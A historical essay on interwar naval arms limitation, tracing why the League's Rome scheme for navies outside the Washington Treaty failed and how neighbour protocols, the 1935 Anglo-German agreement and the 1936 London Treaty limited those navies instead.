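The signatories had surplus warships that a poor navy might have wanted very much, but the treaty's ban on transfers prevented them from offering these as an inducement. At least one outsider was interested. The Timaru Herald's *Soviet Naval Ambitions* (1924), a cable from Moscow, reported on 21 June 1924 that Leon Trotsky, the Soviet war commissar, had told the Naval Academy that Russia had negotiated with "an Asiatic Island State" to buy several of its most modern warships for the Far East. Earlier reports, apparently from official circles, said Moscow had suggested that Japan hand over the ships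 it had to scrap under the Washington Treaty as compensation for northern Sakhalin, which Japanese troops were occupying.

The unnamed state was almost certainly Japan, since no other island state in Asia had modern warships to sell. No sale followed. Under the treaty's timetable, Japan should have made the ships in question unfit for war by February 1924, so the Soviets would have been asking for hulks. Japan also had reasons not to arm a neighbour whose territory it was holding. The episode shows demand for surplus ships, but it does not show that the ban stopped this sale.

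### Officers, Soviets and Americans

The naval officers at Rome had no power to bargain, which is another common explanation for the failure. But their governments had the report from March to June and could have authorised a compromise. If Britain was right that a second meeting would get no further, the officers were stating their governments' positions fairly accurately.

Using officers as delegates may also have done harm by making it harder for governments to compromise. A government that accepted less than its delegate had called necessary for security would have had to justify the risk. This was especially awkward for Spain, whose delegate had published his reasons for wanting 105,000 tons. Private talks between foreign ministries might have made concessions easier, though there is no evidence that any government wanted to make them.

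The Soviet demands were a more serious obstacle. They included closing the Baltic and the Dardanelles, which a table of tonnages could not do. Sweden would have found it very hard to ratify a limit while the Soviet fleet, the largest in the Baltic, had none. But the Soviet demands cannot explain the failure elsewhere. The South American navies shared no sea with the Soviet navy, and Spain objected to its own allotment. A convention for South America alone, or for the western Mediterranean, could have gone ahead without the Soviet Union. But the League wanted to include all states at once, so the objections of the most difficult one could defeat the whole scheme.

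American absence probably mattered least. The United States might have helped in South America, where it had supplied Argentina's dreadnoughts and had a naval mission advising Brazil. But it did take part in the League's talks on the arms trade, which offer a rough test of how much its participation could achieve. Those talks led to a conference in May 1925 and a signed convention, but too few states ratified the convention for it to enter into force. It seems that American help could get a text as far as signature, a stage the naval scheme never came close to reaching.

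The most important of these explanations is that the outsiders had nothing to gain. This was true of every outsider, including those with no interest in the Baltic, and it would still have been true if ministers had attended or an American had taken part. The dispute over how to set a quota made matters worse, but states that badly want an agreement can usually settle on a number.

### What the outside navies built

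None of the eleven outside navies laid down or bought a battleship or battlecruiser between 1924 and 1935. They spent their money on refitting old ships and on smaller new ones.

| Outside navy | New capital ships, 1924–1935 | Main work on larger warships |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | None | Refitted three dreadnoughts and sent one from the Baltic to the Black Sea |
| Spain | None | Laid down two cruisers with 8-inch guns in 1928 |
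| Argentina | None | Refitted both dreadnoughts; bought two cruisers with 7.5-inch guns from Italy |
| Brazil | None | Began modernising one dreadnought |
| Chile | None | Had its dreadnought refitted in Britain |
| Turkey | None | Repaired its battlecruiser with French help |
| Greece | None | Kept its two old battleships; never took delivery of a half-built battlecruiser in Germany |
| Sweden | None | Built a cruiser that carried seaplanes |
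| Netherlands | None | Built light cruisers |
| Norway and Denmark | None | Built small craft only |

The naval construction that people expected in 1924 did not happen. In 1927 neither Brazil nor Chile started the battleship that the Auckland Star had reported they were planning, and the Soviet Union laid down no battleships until 1938.

Spain came closest, at least in press reports. In January 1930, as the five Washington powers were meeting in London, *Spain Rebuilds Fleet* (*Sun*, Auckland, 1930) relayed a report by the *Daily Telegraph*'s naval correspondent that Spain, free of treaty obligations, would soon begin two battleships of more than 25,000 tons. Each would carry six or eight 15-inch guns.

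With two such ships and its two surviving dreadnoughts, Spain would have had a little over 80,000 tons, roughly what the experts had allotted it six years before. If the new ships had replaced the dreadnoughts, the total would have been far lower. Either way, a signed quota would hardly have interfered with the plan. The ships also fell within the Washington ceilings, so British firms could legally have helped to build them. Spain's dictator, Miguel Primo de Rivera, resigned within a week of the report, the monarchy fell in 1931, and Spain never laid the ships down.

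In 1929 Finland, which had not been at Rome, laid down the only new ships that counted as capital ships, the coast-defence ships *Väinämöinen* and *Ilmarinen*. They displaced only about 3,900 tons each, but their 10-inch guns made them capital ships under the Washington definition. The League's first draft gave states like Finland a quota of zero, so Finland could not have built either ship if it had signed that draft.

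Finland's two small coastal defence ships are the clearest case in these years of ships that the original scheme would have ruled out. They were meant to defend a coast near the main Soviet naval base, and no one had hoped to prevent ships of that kind. Finland might well have refused to sign, or obtained an exception, since the Assembly had asked for special consideration for new states.

### Money, shipyards and the limits on other navies

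Cost is a large part of the reason the column in the table is empty. Britain's *Nelson*, completed in 1927 close to the Washington maximum, cost about £7.5 million. The entire loan that the League arranged to rescue Hungary would not have paid for two such ships. Greece needed its money to settle about a million refugees, which it was doing with the League's help.

Few outsiders had yards that could build capital ships, either. Only Spain and Russia had built dreadnoughts at home, and Spain had relied on British firms. Russian industry had since suffered far more than Spain's. In 1923, a few months before the Rome meeting, the Soviet government sold the hulls of three unfinished battlecruisers to German shipbreakers. The sale limited the Soviet fleet over the next ten years more than anything in the Rome scheme could have.

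Poverty was only part of the explanation, though. A navy that could not afford a new battleship might be able to afford a second-hand one, as Greece and Chile had, but the ban on transfers prevented such purchases. It is impossible to know how many ships outsiders would have bought, since even a cheap battleship was expensive to run. But of all the limits in force in the 1920s, the ban is the most likely to have kept an outside fleet smaller than it would otherwise have been, and it worked without any outsider's consent.

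The treaty may also have made countries outside it less eager to build. France and Italy could start replacing old capital ships in 1927, but France waited until 1932 and Italy until 1934. Spain had less reason to hurry while its neighbours were not launching new battleships, and the Soviet Union had less reason while Britain and Japan were not. This effect is hard to separate from that of the shortage of money, which gave the outsiders another reason for restraint at the same time.

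For the years up to 1935, then, the failure at Rome cost very little. The quotas would have limited fleets that were not growing.

### Would a quota have encouraged building?

A signed convention might even have made things worse by encouraging countries to build more ships. Most of the allotments were larger than the existing fleets, and an admiral in Rio de Janeiro or Santiago could have argued that his country should build up to its limit. Parity would have strengthened that argument, because any tonnage Chile left unused would have put it behind Brazil.

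What happened with cruisers gives some support to this fear. Once the Washington Treaty had set a maximum size for cruisers, the major navies soon began building to it. Spain was not bound by the treaty, but its two cruisers of 1928 also had 8-inch guns and a nominal displacement of 10,000 tons. The maximum became the standard, partly because nobody wanted a cruiser weaker than the strongest one a rival could have.

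Total tonnage worked differently, at least for France and Italy. Both left their right to new battleships unused for years, although they were richer than any South American state and deeply suspicious of each other. Brazil and Chile would have had an even stronger financial reason to wait. But neither had faced the temptation of a newly granted quota that a rival might fill first, so whether they would have waited is uncertain. By the end of 1930, the Depression had cut their export earnings and left them little money for new ships.

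## How else were outside navies limited between 1925 and 1935?

After the Rome scheme failed, governments tried other ways to limit navies outside the Washington system. The League of Nations drafted a convention for every navy in the world and submitted it to a conference in 1932, but the conference ended without agreeing on any naval limits. Turkey signed naval protocols with Greece and the Soviet Union, and Britain signed a separate naval agreement with Germany in June 1935.

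### A draft convention for every navy

In December 1925 the League set up a Preparatory Commission to draft a treaty covering land, sea and air forces, and the commission finished in December 1930. According to Hall, naval advisers from the five Washington powers wrote the naval chapter. They could draw on the London Naval Treaty of April 1930, in which Britain, the United States and Japan had limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well as their capital ships. France and Italy had refused those extra limits.

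The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) would have set a total tonnage for each state's fleet in one table and divided that total among types of ship in another. But the commission left the tables blank, putting off the question that the officers at Rome had failed to settle. The states appear only as A, B, C and so on, and the conference was to fill in the numbers.

The rules for individual ships were much more complete. The normal Washington ceilings for capital ships and aircraft carriers would apply to every state, and no submarine could exceed 2,000 tons. The commission called these figures illustrative, though most came from the existing treaties. Article 17 would have barred every state from acquiring a ship above the limits or letting its yards build one for anyone else. The Washington rules had restricted an outsider only when it bought from a signatory, so Article 17 would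 also have covered countries that built ships in their own yards. Article 21 would have extended the Washington ban on transferring warships to every state that signed.

The draft also made allowances for small navies. A navy of up to 100,000 tons in total could move tonnage freely between types of surface ship, for example by giving up a cruiser to build destroyers. Larger navies would have less freedom. Hall writes that the smaller powers had asked for this flexibility, and that Britain had it limited to surface ships so that no small state could turn its whole allowance into submarines. Surface warships of 600 tons or less would not count towards the total.

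The 1930 draft also made an allowance for coast-defence ships, which the Washington definition counted as capital ships because of their guns. It created a separate class for ships of up to 8,000 tons with guns above 8 inches, for states that had no capital ship above that tonnage. Sweden and Finland could have kept such ships without having them counted as a battle fleet.

Each state would have had to report a new warship's displacement, dimensions and largest gun to the League within a month of laying the keel, and again within a month of completing the ship. A Permanent Disarmament Commission would have investigated complaints and published a report at least once a year. But under Article 50, a government that saw a change of circumstances as a threat to its security could have suspended any of the limits immediately, as long as it told the others and explained why, whereas the Washington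 Treaty had required two years' notice to leave.

The draft kept existing treaties in force, including the Treaty of Versailles. Germany objected because this would preserve its inferior position, and the Soviet Union objected that the draft did not go far enough. The League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932) also notes reservations by Yugoslavia and Finland on the article about total tonnage. Both were new states with small fleets, so they probably feared a total based on their existing ships.

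### Sixty states at Geneva

The Disarmament Conference opened on 2 February 1932 with sixty states present, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Hall found that the British Admiralty did not want to reduce its own fleet further, but hoped the conference would limit navies that had no limits yet and bring France and Italy fully into the London system.

The delegations disagreed even more about how to set limits than the officers at Rome had. The League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932) lists their suggestions, most of which applied to armies and air forces as well as navies:

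| State | Proposed basis for limits |
|---|---|
| Turkey | The same limit for every country, reached within ten years |
| Denmark | A percentage cut from existing levels over three years, with some adjustments |
| Soviet Union | Cuts in proportion to existing forces, with smaller cuts for the weakest states |
| China | Territory, population, frontiers and coasts, communications, security and resources |
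| Germany | The disarmament in the peace treaties as a model for everyone |
| Chile | Regional agreements for Latin America |

Most of these favoured the country that proposed them. Taken literally, Turkey's would have entitled it to a fleet as large as Britain's.

In April the conference turned to qualitative limits and asked its technical commissions to identify the most offensive weapons. Each delegation tended to call its own weapons defensive and the ones it lacked offensive. The naval commission could not agree on whether submarines, aircraft carriers or large battleships were offensive.

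In June, President Hoover tried to break the deadlock by proposing to cut capital ships by a third and carriers, cruisers and destroyers by a quarter. Submarine tonnage would fall by a third or to 35,000 tons, whichever was lower. Sweden, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Greece, Turkey and Brazil were among the many states that accepted. Their acceptance is weak evidence that outside navies were ready for limits, because Hoover's cuts applied mainly to tonnages fixed by the Washington and London treaties. None of the seven had a tonnage fixed by those treaties, or anything close to 35,000 tons of submarines.

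The British disliked the plan because they thought they needed a fixed number of ships, whatever other countries had. In Hall's judgement, the conference "virtually washed its hands of naval matters". In July it asked the parties to the Washington and London treaties to discuss naval cuts among themselves and report back, although the outside navies had come to Geneva for a treaty that would include them.

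The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed a simpler plan in March 1933. No signatory would start building a capital ship before a new conference of all naval powers in 1935, except that Italy could build one to match a new French ship. Signatories could build other warships only to replace old ones. The plan resembled the status quo rule of 1924, but it was less threatening to states with weak fleets because it would have lasted only a few years. Many smaller states liked the plan, and the disarmament conference adopted it as the basis for further talks.

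Germany left the conference and the League in October 1933, after refusing to wait several years before it could rearm. The conference did no serious naval work after that, and its steering committee adjourned for good in February 1935. The conference failed largely because France wanted security guarantees before it would disarm and Germany wanted equality with France. The outside navies had little to do with the failure, but the Franco-German dispute over armies delayed any limits on navies such as Brazil's or Sweden's.

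### Notice between neighbours

At Rome, Greece had asked for equality with Turkey, which had no delegate there. In October 1930 the two governments negotiated directly and signed a treaty of friendship and a naval protocol in Ankara. Vasilis Kollaros writes in *How Venizelos dealt with Kemal's "Blue Homeland"* that neither country could order or build warships without telling the other beforehand, a duty known as advance notification. This would give the two governments time to prevent an arms race and explain themselves "in a spirit of complete honesty".

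Kollaros quotes the protocol as requiring one month's notice but then describes the period as six months. Six is probably right, because a November 1930 newspaper report, *Turkey and Greece*, also gives six.

A more important disagreement is whether the protocol made the two navies equal. The newspaper and an encyclopedia entry, *Ankara, Treaty of (1930)*, call it an agreement on naval parity, but Kollaros writes that the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, knowingly accepted a slight Turkish advantage. Kollaros wrote with a present-day Greek–Turkish dispute in mind, but a comparison of the ships supports his view. Turkey's battlecruiser *Yavuz*, the former *Goeben*, had passed an engine trial in February 1930 and was about twice the size of the Greek flagship, the armoured cruiser *Averof*. The clause he quotes gave both countries equal duties, but it set no tonnages and did not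 make their fleets equal.

Greece had good reasons to accept this. It was short of money after settling its refugees, and finishing the battlecruiser it had ordered in Germany before the war would have been expensive. Its naval officers wanted destroyers and aircraft instead. The protocol did not limit aircraft, and Kollaros suggests that Venizelos may have wanted to move the competition from the sea to the air, where Greece could better afford it.

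Turkey made a similar arrangement with the Soviet Union in March 1931. The New Zealand Herald's *Naval Protocol* (1931), a garbled cable from Constantinople, seems to mean that neither country would build warships to strengthen its squadrons in the Black Sea or nearby waters without six months' notice. The Soviet navy had moved a dreadnought from the Baltic to the Black Sea a year earlier, which gave Turkey a reason to want a warning. The cable mentions only construction, so it is unclear whether transferring another ship would have required notice.

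States on the Black Sea were already familiar with requests for naval information. The Lausanne convention of 1923, which the Soviet Union never ratified, limited the force that an outside power could send through the Turkish straits, partly by reference to the strongest fleet on the Black Sea. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Convention Relating to the Regime of the Straits*, an international commission was to ask each coastal state twice a year how many warships of each type it had in the Black Sea. The protocol of 1931 went further because it covered plans as well as existing ships.

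Notice was easier to agree on than a quota because the same rule could apply to both sides. They did not have to decide how many tons Greece needed, or whether to base the Soviet Union's quota on one sea or four. Each government also received a promise from the neighbour it was worried about, whereas a state that signed at Rome would have limited itself in exchange for promises from countries on other continents.

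The Greek–Turkish protocol was also part of a wider settlement. The treaty of friendship confirmed the border, and an earlier convention that year had settled claims over property left behind when the two countries exchanged populations. The Foundation of the Hellenic World's *The Greek-Turkish friendship convention of 1930* states that Greece agreed to pay £425,000. Without that settlement, six months' warning of a new Turkish cruiser might have made the Greeks more anxious.

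France and Italy were also neighbours, but they failed to agree on their fleets for much of 1930 to 1932. Italy wanted equality and France would not grant it. They disagreed about how large each fleet could be, a question the Turkish protocols avoided. Greece was also willing to stay weaker at sea, a concession neither France nor Italy would make.

The protocols restricted very little. After six months a state could build whatever it liked.

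### Germany's new armoured ships

In 1929 Germany laid down *Deutschland*, the first of three armoured ships that the press called pocket battleships. Each had six 11-inch guns and diesel engines that gave it a very long range. The ships could outgun any cruiser and outrun almost any battleship, and only a few battlecruisers were fast and strong enough to catch and sink one. All three exceeded the 10,000 tons that the Treaty of Versailles allowed.

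*Deutschland* alarmed the French, who responded in 1932 with *Dunkerque*, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons. Italy then wanted a ship to match *Dunkerque*, and in 1934 it laid down two much larger ones. Hall records that German representatives at Geneva asked in April 1933 for a new battleship to offset *Dunkerque*. Germany, unlike the smaller navies outside the Washington Treaty, had thus helped to restart battleship building by two of the treaty's members.

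Histories of the class often report that Germany offered to give up these ships in return for admission to the Washington system with a quota of about 125,000 tons, roughly 24 per cent of Britain's capital-ship quota. Britain and the United States were reportedly willing to make concessions, but France refused to reopen the Treaty of Versailles. The offer is plausible, since admission would have ended Germany's separate and inferior status. But its date and exact terms are much less certain than those of the 1935 agreement, and it may have been only a suggestion.

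In November 1932, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, suggested easing the limits to let Germany have submarines and larger capital ships, provided that new building did not increase its total tonnage. The limits had not been eased when Germany left the conference.

### Thirty-five per cent

In March 1935 Hitler openly rejected the military limits of Versailles and brought back conscription. The next month Germany told Britain that it was building submarines, which Versailles prohibited. Talks with German negotiators led by Joachim von Ribbentrop began in London on 4 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935*. The two governments exchanged notes on 18 June.

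The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) states that the total tonnage of the German fleet would never exceed 35 per cent of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. In principle, the ratio also applied to each type of ship separately. If Germany took more than its share of one type, it would have to take less of another.

Submarines had a separate rule. Germany could claim as much submarine tonnage as the whole Commonwealth had, but promised to stay within 45 per cent unless it decided that circumstances required more. The London Treaty had allowed Britain 52,700 tons of submarines. On that figure, the calculation works like this:

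| Rule | Share of British tonnage | German submarine tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratio | 35 per cent | 18,445 |
| Limit that Germany promised to observe | 45 per cent | 23,715 |
| Equality, which Germany could claim later | 100 per cent | 52,700 |

The actual limit would depend on the submarine tonnage the Commonwealth had, so it could be lower than this. At 45 per cent, Germany would have 5,270 tons more than under the ordinary ratio, and would have to give up the same tonnage in other ships. To reach equality, it would have to give up another 28,985 tons of other ships. But the agreement did not limit the number of boats. Germany's first submarines were small, about 250 tons each, and the 23,715 tons allowed at 45 per cent would have been enough for 94 of them.

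Germany could go above 45 per cent after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion" with Britain. The note did not require Britain to agree. The overall ratio of 35 per cent was firmer. If another country's building upset the general balance, Germany could ask Britain to re-examine the situation, but the ratio would stand unless both governments agreed to change it.

A ratio avoided some of the trouble the League had with quotas. Britain and Germany needed to agree on only one main number, and the allowance would adjust as the British fleet changed. But Britain also increased Germany's allowance whenever it enlarged its own navy. After Hitler denounced the agreement, His Majesty's Government (1939) explained that Britain had even had to give Germany forecasts of future British strength so that the Germans could use their full share.

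### Was it a good bargain?

The British government had a reasonable case for accepting the limit that Germany proposed. By 1935 Germany was rearming in defiance of Versailles, no power seemed ready to stop it by force, and Britain risked having no limit at all if it refused. In its 1939 memorandum, the government described the main aim as stability at sea and the avoidance of "unnecessary competition in armaments". German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty* adds that the British hoped to prevent a naval race like the one before 1914 and to keep their naval supremacy.

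The ratio appealed to Britain, whose navy had worldwide duties, because Germany promised to keep to it whatever other countries built. A larger French or Soviet fleet would therefore not automatically lead to a larger German one. Britain also hoped that the agreement would help to bring about a general naval treaty. Both governments wrote this into their notes.

Britain's lead of almost three to one would have been smaller in the waters near Germany, because the British total included ships in the Mediterranean and the Far East, while Germany could keep nearly its whole fleet in the North Sea and the Baltic. The agreement also depended on Hitler keeping his word. According to German History in Documents and Images, he assured his naval commander, Erich Raeder, before the end of June that the fleet would eventually reach full strength and be used against Britain.

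France objected that Britain had rewarded a breach of Versailles and had no right to release Germany by itself from limits in a treaty that many states had signed. In April 1935, at Stresa, Britain had joined France and Italy in opposing the unilateral repudiation of treaties. Two months later it settled the naval question without French consent. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after the notes were exchanged, so it had been building the boat while the ban still applied.

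The French had another reason to object. At their maximum sizes, the warships that Versailles let Germany keep in commission came to 108,000 tons. Thirty-five per cent of the British treaty tonnage was about 420,000 tons, nearly four times as much. For capital ships alone, the 35 per cent share was 183,750 tons, slightly more than France's Washington quota of 175,000. France also had to consider Italy in the Mediterranean, so it could be outnumbered even if the ratio kept Britain comfortably ahead of Germany.

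The legal objection is hard to answer, but in practice France had no better way to hold Germany to the old limits, since it had not used force when Hitler rejected them in March. It could have offered Germany a place in the naval system earlier, on stricter terms. If the reported request for 125,000 tons of capital ships was genuine, the 1935 agreement allowed Germany almost 50% more and let it keep the three armoured ships it had supposedly offered to give up.

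## Why did Britain turn to limits on ship types and separate agreements in 1936?

In July 1935, five weeks after agreeing on a ratio with Germany, Britain publicly gave up ratios as the basis for a general naval treaty, though the German agreement stayed in force. The Washington and London treaties would lapse at the end of 1936, and the British had little hope that the other large navies would again accept fixed shares of tonnage, which Japan had already refused.

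### Japan's demand for parity

The Washington Treaty had given Japan three-fifths of the capital-ship tonnage of Britain or the United States. In talks in London in late 1934, Japan asked instead for a common upper limit for all three navies. Britain offered a compromise in which Japan would be equal in name but would promise to keep to the existing proportions. Hall records that the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira, declined on 19 November, offering only his personal belief that Japan, once it had a common limit, would choose not to build up to it.

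British ministers then worked out a second plan, the "sloping line", which would have let Japan close the gap slowly until 1942 and much faster afterwards. They did not show it to the Americans, who would have opposed any Japanese increase. The Japanese delegates discussed it without instructions from Tokyo. On 29 December Japan gave formal notice that it was leaving the Washington Treaty, and this notice ended the treaty for all five powers two years later.

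During 1935 Britain tried a looser scheme, in which each government would declare its building plans for several years without any treaty ratio. In October Japan rejected that too. The existing treaties required a conference before the end of the year, so the Cabinet called one with little hope of limiting numbers. According to Hall, ministers wanted the blame for a breakdown to fall on Japan, Italy and France. They also hoped to set some limits on the kinds of ships that everyone was about to build.

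The conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, and Japan again proposed a common upper limit, preferably somewhat below the size of its own fleet. New Zealand's delegate, Sir James Parr, said this would cut the British Empire's naval forces by about 40 per cent, according to a United Press Association cable of 15 January 1936. His figure is about right, since the Japanese fleet was then roughly 64 per cent the size of the British one.

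Viscount Monsell, the minister in charge of the British navy, replied that a country with sea routes all over the world needed more ships than one that could keep its fleet at home. He also objected to extending the Japanese plan to every country, because each state, "however slender its resources", would gain the right to build up to equality with its neighbours, and the plan might encourage small navies to do so. The Irish delegate similarly noted that his own state, which had no navy, would have the same theoretical right as everyone else.

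Monsell's warning was weak as a forecast. None of the eleven navies that the Rome scheme was meant to cover had started a battleship in the previous decade, although no treaty stopped them, and a right to parity would not have given them the money to build one. But he had found a real flaw in any universal cap on totals. No single cap could allow Britain the ships it needed and still restrain Sweden or Greece.

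Japan offered to let Britain exceed the common limit because of Britain's wider responsibilities, but insisted on equality with the United States. Britain and the United States both refused. The Japanese delegation withdrew on 15 January, and the other four powers turned to limits on individual ships.

### Ceilings without totals

The United States, France and most of the British Empire signed the new London Treaty on 25 March 1936. The text, which the naval history website NavWeaps reproduces in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, sets no total tonnage for any navy. Its limits apply to single ships:

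| Type of ship | Maximum displacement (tons) | Largest gun (inches) | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 | 14 (conditionally) | Until 1943, none under 17,500 tons or with main guns under 10 inches |
| Small capital ship for coast defence | 8,000 | 14 (conditionally) | Until 1943, none with main guns under 10 inches |
| Aircraft carrier | 23,000 | 6.1 | No more than ten guns above 5.25 inches |
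| Heavy cruiser | No new ships until 1943 | No new ships until 1943 | A party could resume building if others' cruisers threatened its security |
| Other cruisers and destroyers | 8,000 | 6.1 | The same exception allowed cruisers up to 10,000 tons |
| Submarine | 2,000 | 5.1 | None |

Together these rules barred the parties from starting any fighting ship of between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, except aircraft carriers. That ruled out new heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons and ships like the German pocket battleships. Small coast-defence ships such as Finland's two were still allowed, since they would have met every limit in the table.

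The battleship limit stayed at the Washington Treaty's 35,000 tons because the United States would not lower it. Press Association's *Naval Talks*, a report from February 1936, says that Britain had wanted 25,000 tons and the French and Italians 27,500. The French were thinking of the cost. At about £300 a ton in their yards, a 35,000-ton ship would cost £10.5 million and a 27,500-ton ship £8.25 million. The Americans did accept a reduction in guns from 16 inches to 14.

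### Four months' notice

The treaty also required the parties to tell one another what they planned to build. In the first four months of every year, each government had to send the others its annual programme, listing the number of ships of each type and the calibre of their largest guns. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, it had to send that ship's details, including displacement, dimensions, speed, horsepower, guns and torpedo tubes, but not armour.

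A government could not lay a ship's keel until four months after both sets of information had arrived. For example, if its programme reached the other governments on 1 January, it could start the ships on 1 May at the earliest. If it made an important change to a design, it had to notify the others again and wait another four months. It could not start a ship that it had left out of its programmes.

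This was shorter than the six months that Greece, Turkey and the Soviet Union had agreed on in their protocols, but the information was much fuller. Britain had wanted forecasts covering several years. Hall writes that it settled for annual ones partly because it doubted Germany or Japan would accept anything more ambitious while they were hiding what they were building. The treaty didn't provide for inspectors, so governments had to check the declarations with their own attachés and spies.

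Some of these rules also affected countries outside the treaty that bought ships abroad. Under Articles 2 and 18, a shipyard in a party's territory could not exceed the treaty's limits when building for a foreign customer, and the party had to report the customer's ship in the same detail as its own. The Washington Treaty had not required parties to report the guns on such ships.

### Ways out of the limits

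The Washington Treaty had given its parties no quick way to respond to an outsider's ships. The 1936 treaty had four main escape clauses:

| Article | When a party could use it | What the party could do | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Another power's cruiser building affected its security | Build heavy cruisers, or other cruisers up to 10,000 tons | Tell the others why, then follow the usual notice rules |
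| 24 | It was at war | Suspend any of its obligations | Tell the others promptly |
| 25 | A country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a capital ship, carrier or submarine above the ceilings | Exceed the ceilings as far as its security required | Consult for three months |
| 26 | Some other change of circumstances affected its security | Change that year's building programme, but not exceed the ceilings | Consult for three months |

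Article 25 was an escalator clause, which the Americans had wanted. In November 1935 President Roosevelt had authorized his delegates to accept limits on ship types as a second-best result if Japan walked out, as long as the treaty let its parties respond to a non-signatory's larger ships. The parties relied on this article in 1938, when they raised the battleship ceiling to 45,000 tons.

The safeguards were wide, and Hall thinks they "appeared to offer loopholes big enough to steam a battleship through". But it is hard to see how Britain or the United States could have signed without them when Japan was free to build whatever it liked. More seriously, one oversized ship in an outside navy could release every party from the ceilings, so Britain needed the outsiders to accept the limits far more than it had in 1924.

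The 14-inch gun limit depended even more directly on outsiders. Under Article 4, the maximum would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted 14 inches by the time the treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan made clear in June 1936 that it would not accept limits on types, and it had not changed its position by the deadline. Italy had not accepted the lower limit either, so the maximum would have returned to 16 inches even without Japan's refusal.

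Britain gained nothing from the change in the short run. In January 1937 it had started its first new battleships, which were designed for 14-inch guns, and redesigning them would have delayed them by about eighteen months. The Americans, who could more easily wait, gave their next two ships 16-inch guns. Japan had removed the lower limit by declining to sign, and had given up nothing to do so.

### Why outsiders got separate agreements

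Germany and the Soviet Union could not join the 1936 treaty just by signing it. Article 31 in the NavWeaps text allows accession only for countries that had signed the London Treaty of 1930 but not the 1936 treaty. Japan, Italy, Ireland and South Africa were the four countries that qualified. Ireland and South Africa had stayed out because they had no warships. The article offered more than the Washington Treaty had, but it excluded every outside navy that had been at Rome.

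The British had planned to bring Germany and the Soviet Union into the conference once agreement was near, but French and Japanese objections kept both countries out. The French refused to take part alongside Germany because, as the Press Association reported, its presence might look like forgiveness for breaking the Treaty of Versailles. Their objection had grown stronger since June 1935, when Britain accepted a larger German fleet without properly consulting them.

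To get round this, Britain suggested that the conference sign nothing except perhaps a protocol, and that the four remaining powers circulate a draft treaty through their embassies for all naval powers to amend and sign. France agreed, although the process might have taken six months. The United States did not agree, and its chief delegate, Norman Davis, said that his delegation had to leave before the end of March, that the Senate would not understand the protocol, and that Congress would adjourn too early to ratify a later treaty.

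In late February, British officials therefore decided to offer Germany a separate agreement containing the same limits on ship types. They then realised that a second Anglo-German naval agreement would displease the Soviet Union, so they decided to offer the Soviets one too. With separate agreements, France did not have to sign anything alongside Germany, and the Americans could go home with a finished treaty.

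Italy nearly prevented even this agreement. The Otago Daily Times' *The Naval Conference* (1936) relays a report that an Italian admiral had asked for concessions on the British fleet in the Mediterranean and on the sanctions the League had imposed over Italy's invasion of Abyssinia. On 27 February Italy announced that it could not sign while sanctions lasted, and France then hesitated to sign without Italy. Talk of a treaty between Britain, the United States and Germany helped to persuade France, which agreed to be the third signatory on 3 March, four days before German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland.

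The Rhineland crisis made the German agreement more urgent for Britain. On 18 March, a week before the signing, the Cabinet decided not to ratify the new treaty until Germany had accepted its terms separately. The treaty was due to come into force on 1 January 1937 but did so almost seven months late.

Even in separate talks, the outsiders' decisions depended on one another. Germany would accept the limits only if the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet government worried about its smaller neighbours. Britain sent invitations to Germany, the Soviet Union, Japan, Italy, Poland, Turkey and the four Scandinavian countries, including Finland. Hall's list includes none of the South American states, nor Spain, Greece or the Netherlands. The League had tried to satisfy every navy that had a capital ship, whereas Britain could concentrate on the navies that might block agreement with Germany or the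 Soviet Union.

### Was this easier for an outsider to accept?

A limit on ship types avoided most of the disputes that had broken up the Rome meeting. The same ceiling applied to every navy, so nobody had to rank Spain against Brazil or choose a baseline year. Each government could still decide how many ships it needed. The American republics had endorsed the Washington ceilings at Santiago in 1923 on the same terms.

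An outsider also received early information about other countries' ships, which the Rome scheme had not offered. This was worth less to countries with more to hide. According to Hall, it was the only advantage Japan could have gained from joining, and the Japanese preferred to keep their own plans secret. A small navy with modest plans gave up much less by sharing them. Poland and the Scandinavian countries readily agreed in principle and signed in 1938, but Turkey raised so many objections that its talks were still going on in 1939.

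Limits on ship types alone were easier to agree on, but they let a state build as many ships as it could afford. Under them, the Soviet Union could build all the battleships it had reportedly asked for at Rome, as long as it gave notice. The London Treaty itself set no total for any navy, although Germany still had its 35 per cent ratio from 1935 and the Soviet Union later accepted a cap on one type of cruiser.

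A common limit on the size of battleships favours the country that can build the most of them, because a weaker navy cannot make up for its smaller numbers with bigger ships. This probably helps explain why Japan would not discuss limits on ship types without limits on the total size of fleets. In May 1936 it denied rumours that it was designing a giant battleship, but the rumours were true. The *Yamato*, which Japan laid down in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

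### What did the Admiralty want?

The historian Joseph Maiolo sees British naval diplomacy as a way of preserving British power. *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?* (Maiolo, 2014) rejects the idea that the navy was declining and points to the Admiralty's efforts to hamper the rise of other naval powers. His earlier book, *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany 1933-39*, argues that the Admiralty had more rational and complex reasons for negotiating with Germany than previous studies had suggested. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* classes the book as a revisionist answer to histories of "decline" and "retreat", and names Admiral Chatfield, the navy's professional head, as its key figure.

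Much of the evidence in Hall's thesis fits this view. By June 1935 the Admiralty had made limits on ship types its highest priority, and it badly wanted more details of German construction. Chatfield chaired the committee that negotiated the ceilings. Britain's navy was the world's largest but had many old ships, so a new type of foreign warship could force it to build expensive replacements, as the pocket battleships had forced France to do. If other countries built only familiar types, Britain could plan against them.

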